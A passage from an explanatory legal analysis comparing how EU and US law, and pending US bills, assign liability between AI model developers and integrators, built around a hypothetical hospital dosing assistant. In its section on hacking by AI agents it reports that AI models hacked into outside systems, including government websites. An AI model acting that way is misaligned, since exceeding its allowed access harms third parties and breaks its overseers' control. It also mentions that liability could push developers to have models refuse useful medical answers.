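Article 3 of the Act defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", two terms that US courts have argued over. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both. The Act therefore addresses misuse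 more explicitly than the directive's test of defect does.

An integrator that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is the provider of that product. A company can also become a provider unintentionally by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing another system for a high-risk use. In Hacker and Holweg's reading, an employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT to screen a few job candidates, even if staff check every result.

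Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had a separate duty to give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the model is one of the most powerful, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. US law has no equivalent duty outside the law of warnings. The duty seems to cover limitations such as a known tendency to misplace decimal points. An injured person might argue that breaching the duty triggers the directive's presumption of defect. The developer would answer that a documentation rule isn't a safety requirement meant to protect patients.

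According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A dosing program would probably be a medical device and so fall under the later date. Until then, a patient could not rely on a breach of these duties, though the existing rules on medical devices apply.

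### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, proposed that this should happen only if the modification uses at least a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission kept that fraction as an indicative test in its guidelines of July 2025.

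Fine-tuning takes so little compute compared with the original training that very few integrators will reach the threshold. Hacker and Holweg accept the threshold as a clear starting point but object that small changes can have large effects. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, and some changes, such as a new system prompt, involve no training at all. They would add a brief check of the likely consequences and treat modifiers as providers whenever the check reveals a major new risk.

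Under their test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make anyone a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would not normally count either, while training that removes a model's safeguards would, however little computation it took. The test tracks danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but it is less predictable. It also relies on small firms to judge their own risks, and they may know too little about the model to do so.

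### The gap between status and liability

A company's role under the AI Act does not determine whether it must compensate an injured person. Under the Act, an integrator that lightly fine-tunes a model is not its provider and has no duty to evaluate it. The directive still makes the integrator liable for defects in the finished product, including any that were in the model from the start. The integrator may be able to recover the money from the developer if their contract allows.

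Hacker and Holweg want to narrow this gap by using one definition of substantial modification for both laws, so that every new provider of a model would also be its new manufacturer. They argue that the AI Act's definition should govern the directive because the Act is the more specific safety law. A single definition would be simpler, but the Act's was written for high-risk systems, and they extend it to general-purpose models only by analogy. A court could instead apply the directive's own test of whether the change created or increased a hazard. The Commission's one-third figure would be a poor substitute for that test, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a patient is in danger.

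Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the original developer and the company that modified its model by comparing the two versions, as an expert might in a US case. The modifier alone should pay if only its version produces the harmful answer in a significant share of tests. If the original model and the modification both contributed, the companies may be jointly liable. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary store of unmodified models, so that the originals remain available for such tests. A new law could then presume fault or a defect when a developer had not deposited its model.

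According to a footnote, the conclusion that the original developer is not liable for a modifier's errors assumes that the developer no longer controls the modified model and gave adequate instructions. The assumption about control holds for downloaded weights. When a customer tunes and runs a copy on the developer's computers, comparing that copy with the original model shows where the error came from but may not release the developer from liability.

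### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Claims that fall outside the Product Liability Directive depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

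The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Hacker and Holweg suspect that the withdrawal was a hasty attempt to simplify AI regulation. They consider the loss significant because an individual may be unable to prove who was at fault in a long supply chain. The gap affects people who suffer discrimination, defamation or purely financial loss, and patients who want to sue a hospital for using a product carelessly.

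National courts can fill part of this gap. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but had to act once it was told about a harmful one. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, also allow claims for breaking a law that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a law.

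The European Parliament is divided over whether to try again to pass AI liability rules. In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left group, for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps the withdrawal had left. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting the Commission's president were split.

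### The dosing assistant

Suppose the hospital is in a member state that has adopted the directive, and that both the assistant and the model reached the market after 8 December 2026. The patient's claim against the integrator is simple, because a tenfold dose is probably an obvious malfunction and the integrator is liable for the model inside its product. To claim against the developer, the patient must show that the model was defective, and could ask the court to order disclosure of the decimal-error reports and the logs. The developer could blame the missing review message on the integrator's design, but the missing message does not explain the wrong dose. If the training on hospital notes caused the error, the patient could argue that the developer controlled that training because it offered it as a service.

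| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Unsettled | Very probably, as software or a component |
| Who must prove that the component rule protects the developer, or does not? | The patient, in California | The developer |
| Does the review term protect the developer? | Perhaps, if relying on the integrator was reasonable | Not if the model was defective |
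| Does the nurse's or hospital's mistake reduce what the developer owes the patient? | In some states | No |
| What could the developer have to pay first, if liable? | $300,000 to $2 million, depending on the state | The full loss |

National law sets damages for pain and suffering, so the full loss may be less than $2 million in some countries. The developer could then seek repayment from the integrator under their contract, but would bear the integrator's share if the integrator were insolvent. The patient's claim against the hospital would still depend on national rules, which normally require proof of fault.

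## Proposals to change who pays

The European Union extended its product liability law to cover software. The United States has no federal equivalent, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, both think this law would work better than new rules. But the policy depends on courts deciding whether the developer or its customer should pay, and few precedents settle that question.

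Some legislative proposals would make developers pay more often, and others would make them pay less often. The proposals differ on who counts as the manufacturer, how they treat misuse, which later changes shift liability, whether contracts can transfer the cost, and whether they would override state law. None of the federal measures appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

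### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, is the fullest attempt to write federal product liability rules for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it appears to remain with the Judiciary Committee. The bill would treat every AI system as a product. Its definition of an AI system covers software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions using machine learning or other computational methods, which would include general-purpose models and probably spam filters.

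Under the proposed federal statute, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered AI system. That would include both the company that trained the model and the integrator that built a product around it. An injured person could sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. They could also bring a strict liability claim over a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which would write the *Barker* rule on foreseeable misuse into federal law.

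The bill also deals with Ramakrishnan's objection that nobody designs the dangerous tendencies that emerge in training. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", along with the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning. A plaintiff who alleges a careless design would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design, but a jury could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. That inference comes from the 1998 Restatement.

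Few changes by a deployer would shift liability away from the developer. A deliberate change counts as a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function, design or use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Even then, the developer escapes strict liability only for harm that the change alone caused. In the dosing example, the developer sold the fine-tuning service, so it would struggle to argue that it had not authorised the training. It would have a better argument about the missing review message, because its terms required one, but the patient would reply that any developer should anticipate customers dropping that step.

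A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer on request, as long as the developer is a party to the case and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then seek repayment. This protects the patient when the developer can't pay, but it also gives a hospital a reason to check its suppliers' finances.

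The drafting is weakest where both companies are at fault. Each would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", wording that mixes two rules for dividing damages. A developer that bore 15 per cent of the fault for the $2 million injury could read the clause as limiting its liability to $300,000, while the patient could read it as allowing a claim against the developer for the full $2 million.

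The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary confirms that this applies both to contracts between companies and to terms that consumers accept. A liability cap set at one year's fees looks vulnerable. An integrator's promise to repay the developer might remain enforceable, because an indemnity shifts a loss without limiting it and the bill does not expressly ban indemnities. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

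Bexis (2025), writing on a drug and device litigation blog, objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots as the cause of teenagers' deaths although no court had ruled that they were. Bexis also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which matters little because copies of a model are identical. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

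The economic objection has some merit because the bill's definition of a developer has no threshold for size or revenue, and its strict liability claim covers "distribution" as well as sale. A volunteer who gives away a small prediction tool could therefore face the same claim as OpenAI, whereas the European directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. The bill would also allow claims for purely financial and reputational harm, which product law has mostly left to contract, and it would apply to injuries that happened before it passed.

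### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* avoids the size problem by covering only the most capable models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a template for state legislatures. The act defines a frontier model as one that works across at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death or serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure bracketed for each state to set, and companies that develop, maintain or control a frontier model.

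Such a model would be a product even if the developer delivered it as a service, and its outputs would count as part of the product whether or not anyone foresaw them. That would defeat the argument from *Rodgers* that recommendations are not products, but not the First Amendment argument, because a state statute cannot override the Constitution.

The frontier developer would be the manufacturer of its model, with one narrow exception. To use it, the developer would have to prove that somebody else had changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompts and document retrieval would never qualify, nor would a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

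That last phrase would affect publishers of open-weight models most. These publishers know that people strip safeguards from published weights, so they would still count as the manufacturers of the stripped copies. Under *Robinson*, by contrast, a maker can escape a design claim when a customer deliberately defeats a safety device. The model would still have to be defective under state law, so the bill does not make a developer pay for an integrator's bad screen design when the model is sound.

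Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A court would then divide the loss by weighing how much each contributed to the harm and to the defect, what each knew about the model, and how close its actions were to the injury. A company that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the others. The Future of Life Institute (2026) summarises this as sharing liability by actual contribution, which describes the final division among the defendants but not the victim's right to collect the full loss from any one of them.

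The bill's definition of a deployer is too broad for that rule. It includes anyone who uses a frontier model, so on a literal reading, a nurse who acted on the wrong dose could owe the patient the full $2 million alongside the developer. The bill would be better if it excluded individual employees.

The bill would void any contract term that makes another company in the chain indemnify a frontier developer. The institute argues that developers use such terms to push losses onto firms with little ability to test the model or make it safe. A developer could still agree to indemnify an integrator. It could also charge medical customers more or require them to carry insurance, so some of the cost would reach integrators through prices. Integrators would still be better off in one respect, because a start-up can plan for a higher price but may not survive an indemnity claim after a death.

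Courts would consider misuse when deciding whether a product was defective. They would ask whether the safeguards could resist foreseeable attempts to get round them, whether the developer had tested for the removal of safeguards, and whether integrators had received usable documentation of known limitations. Other claims under state law would remain available.

A companion bill would go further by treating frontier development as an ultra-hazardous activity when a model causes catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Classifying an activity as ultra-hazardous only after it causes such harm is odd in theory, but it spares ordinary uses from strict liability. No state appears to have enacted either bill.

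### California's rule on autonomy

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame other people. The model bill would bar the same defence, and also the defence that a model acted unexpectedly.

AB 316 may have little practical effect, since Ramakrishnan found no developer that had defended itself by calling its model unpredictable. Still, it is easier to rule out a defence before companies rely on it.

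| | AI LEAD Act | Institute's product liability bill | California's AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the manufacturer? | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | The developer of a frontier model | Left to existing law |
| Misuse | Covered if reasonably foreseeable | Part of the test of safeguards and testing | Defendant may argue it was unforeseeable |
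| Change that shifts liability | One the developer neither authorised nor anticipated | One the developer could not foresee and proves caused the harm | Left to existing law |
| Contracts | No waivers or unreasonable limits | No indemnities for the developer, no waivers or limits | Left to existing law |
| Other state law | Survives unless it conflicts | Survives | Survives |
| Status | In committee | Not adopted | In force |

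### Hacking by AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, Congress considered liability for hacking by AI models, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites. At a Senate hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), Hawley called agents a product and argued that people who make them recklessly should be responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state tort law could already reach some of these cases. He warned that hacking statutes may require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

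The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the bill as introduced would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and create both criminal and civil liability.

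A bill proposed by US senators sets separate liability tests for developers and operators of AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

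Before the announcement, Roll Call had described Hawley's plan as covering "reckless design". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If the final text keeps the lower standard of what a company should have known, a developer could be prosecuted for carelessness, which normally leads to a civil suit. Nearly every capable coding model can hack to some degree, so a case would depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

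An integrator that builds an agent on a rented model could count as a developer, an operator or both. The bill would not help the hospital patient, because the case involved no hacking.

A House proposal may reach further. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to a second notice from Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. The draft is open for comment and is not yet a bill. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

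### Bills that would protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors their tools make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model and tell professionals about its known limitations and failures. NBC News reports that the bill would not cover self-driving vehicles or protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct. Lummis says licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice and decisions.

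The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary rule for prescription drugs but gives developers broader protection. In many states, a drug company that properly warns the doctor can still be liable for a defective product. Under the RISE Act, a developer that disclosed its model's tendency to misplace decimal points could keep its immunity without fixing the problem, even if it was avoidable. An injured patient would then have to recover damages from the professional or the hospital, neither of which can repair the model. Because most injury claims rest on state law, the immunity would work mainly by displacing that law.

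The case for the bill is strongest when a professional exercises real judgment, as a lawyer does when checking a draft contract, and weaker when a program gives a busy nurse one number.

Some state measures offer protection in return for following a safety standard. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 but since stalled, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend some injury suits. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, but only from action by the state attorney general, so it doesn't affect an injured person's suit.

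The value of a safe harbour depends on its standard. A certificate for a general-purpose model would have to be a useful indication of safety in hospitals, banks and lorries, even though the certifier had examined only the model. Product law usually treats compliance with a standard as evidence of safety rather than proof, and both the AI LEAD Act and the institute's bill keep that approach.

The Illinois product liability bills that David Warnick describes in the Chambers guide would leave a manufacturer liable for a language model that another company built. The state's Senate Bill 3444 would instead protect frontier developers from liability for the gravest harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published their safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senate Bill 3444 does not appear to have become law.

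Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe damages for one death but nothing for a hundred. Supporters could answer that a disaster on that scale might bankrupt the company anyway, so the threat of damages adds little and safety plans do more good. That argument supports regulating catastrophic risk directly, but it is a poor reason to remove liability as well, because publishing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and a large developer could still pay for many harms above the bill's threshold.

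The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would go further. Its position is that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If "misuse" included carelessness, it would cover the integrator's removal of the review message, and Congress would repeal, for AI alone, much of the law of foreseeable misuse that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on.

The Institute for Law & AI argues for the opposite reform. It notes that under existing law, a criminal's deliberate act or alteration of a model may break the chain of causation back to the developer. Criminals are hard to deter and can rarely pay, so their victims may go uncompensated. The institute would make clear that the companies best able to prevent malicious use are responsible for doing so. A rule that covered only careless security would be easier to justify than one that covered every crime, because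 developers could avoid liability by taking ordinary precautions.

### Would state law survive?

Because product liability is state law, a federal clause overriding state law could change more than any of the liability bills. Senate leaders were negotiating such a clause in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block an unsafe model, let the company challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

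Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month, and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Solender (2026) writes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out House action before a recess that lasted until after the election. No agreed text appears to have followed by early December.

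The negotiators' duty of care would not necessarily help an injured person. A patient couldn't sue for breach of a duty that only the commerce secretary can enforce, unless Congress or a court allowed it. The duty is also limited to catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a wrong dose given to one patient. If the same bill overrode state tort law, the patient would lose a claim and gain nothing, but the claim would be unaffected if the bill overrode only state AI safety statutes.

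Another draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), is a House proposal by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. An ordinary jury verdict under *Barker* probably doesn't target AI development, because the same rule applies to other products, such as ladders. The Future of Life Institute's bill would be much more vulnerable to preemption if a state adopted it, because it names frontier developers as its subject. AB 316 falls somewhere in between, because it also applies to people who only use AI.

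The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the bill would override some state rules while letting states give greater protection, and that its savings clause could leave a good deal of general state law in place. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* separates regulation from common law more clearly. It would delay new AI regulations for a three-year "learning period" but reinforce the common law to hold companies accountable. A patient could still bring an ordinary claim, and developers would avoid fifty sets of new rules.

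### Strict liability, product liability or negligence

Scholars disagree about which liability rule these statutes should adopt. Weil wants strict liability, under which the patient would have to prove only that the model caused the harm. The institute's companion bill and Ohm's testimony also favor this approach. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues for product liability in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). The patient would then also have to identify a defect, as the AI LEAD Act and the institute's main bill generally require. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence but would let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions. The developer could respond with evidence of the care it took.

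In the dosing case, the three rules could easily lead to the same verdict. A tenfold error looks like a malfunction, and a feasible safeguard may well exist. The rules lead to different verdicts when a developer did everything a careful company would do, or when the danger comes from how widely people use a model rather than from a flaw in it.

One way to compare these proposals is by how easily insurers could price the liability. An insurer covering a strictly liable developer has to estimate how often the model will injure people. Under negligence, it must also predict what juries will call careless, so strict liability may be easier to price once there are enough claims to learn from. A harder problem under every rule is that one faulty model can fail in thousands of products at once, while insurers rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year. Joint and several liability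 adds uncertainty because the developer's insurer must also consider whether integrators it has never examined will go bankrupt.

Weil would require developers to carry insurance and, because no policy will cover the largest disasters, would let juries in smaller cases award punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the company had run. Suppose an AI agent causes a modest loss in an incident that reveals a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that catastrophe is $100 million, and the jury might add about that much. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right figure would be $10 million. The proposal is sound in principle but very hard to apply, because nobody has the data to tell those two chances apart.

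As a deterrent, strict liability has the advantage of covering decisions that courts are bad at judging, such as whether to release a model at all. But a company can't lose more than its assets, so liability beyond that amount doesn't deter it further. Negligence covers careless storage and internal use of models, which product law may miss, but only if the victim can prove the carelessness.

Sharkey compares AI with medical products, which the United States governs through both federal regulation and private lawsuits. Because models change after release, she wants regulators to focus more on monitoring products in use, and she expects lawsuits to expose problems and deter companies while that monitoring develops. But settlements can limit what lawsuits expose. *Garcia*, one of the chatbot cases, ended in a settlement whose terms are not public, and regulators learned less from it than they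 would have from a trial. Her argument would be stronger with a rule requiring companies to report injuries even when they settle.

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that strict liability could deprive the public of benefits, such as useful medical answers that a developer might have its model refuse to give. Product liability reduces this problem because courts weigh a design's benefits before finding it defective. Yet the implant cases suggest that the choice of rule may matter less than he implies. Courts very rarely held suppliers of implant materials liable, but Congress found that suppliers were leaving the market, partly because of the cost of litigation. A company deciding whether to serve hospitals may care as much about the cost of being sued as about its chance of winning. This is a reason to adopt procedures for dismissing weak claims early, like those Congress gave to suppliers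 of implant materials.

### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

The rules differ more clearly in their effect on safety research. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 million of injuries, and the repair would cost $2 million. Society gains from the test, and under strict liability the developer does too, because it can spend $3 million to avoid paying $10 million.

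Under negligence, the result depends on what victims can prove. If they can show that skipping the test was careless in only 20 per cent of cases, the expected cost of skipping it is $2 million, and the company saves $1 million by not testing. Testing would save the company money only if victims succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. A company that ran the test and left the flaw alone would be in the worst position, since its own report would prove the victims' case. A developer that doubts it will pay for repairs therefore has a reason not to test.

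Product liability falls between the two. A plaintiff who can show a safer practicable design need not prove that the developer knew about the flaw. But US design claims usually concern foreseeable risks, and it is harder to show that a risk was foreseeable if nobody tested for it.

Strict liability doesn't entirely remove the temptation for developers to avoid studying their models' risks. Test results can help victims trace an injury to the model. Under Weil's proposal, a company's own research into catastrophic risks would also be the best evidence of how large the punitive award should be.

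The bills treat this problem differently. To keep its immunity under the RISE Act, a developer must disclose the failures it knows about, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The AI LEAD Act does better, because a developer can also be liable for failing to warn of risks it should have foreseen. The institute's bill would require frontier developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and would let a court draw conclusions against a company that can't produce them. In the example, that would raise the victims' chance of success and could make the $1 million test worth running.

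Even under this rule, a company could keep perfect records of shallow tests. Courts would still need to decide what a careful developer would have tested, and under the institute's bill they would have to consider the scope, rigour and independence of the testing. Legislators could also encourage candour by barring plaintiffs from using a test report as evidence of fault when the company promptly fixed the problem and told its customers. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already does something similar for repairs made after an injury. Extending the idea to flaws discovered before an injury would protect a developer that looks for flaws and acts on what it finds, but not one that received reports of decimal-point errors and told nobody.
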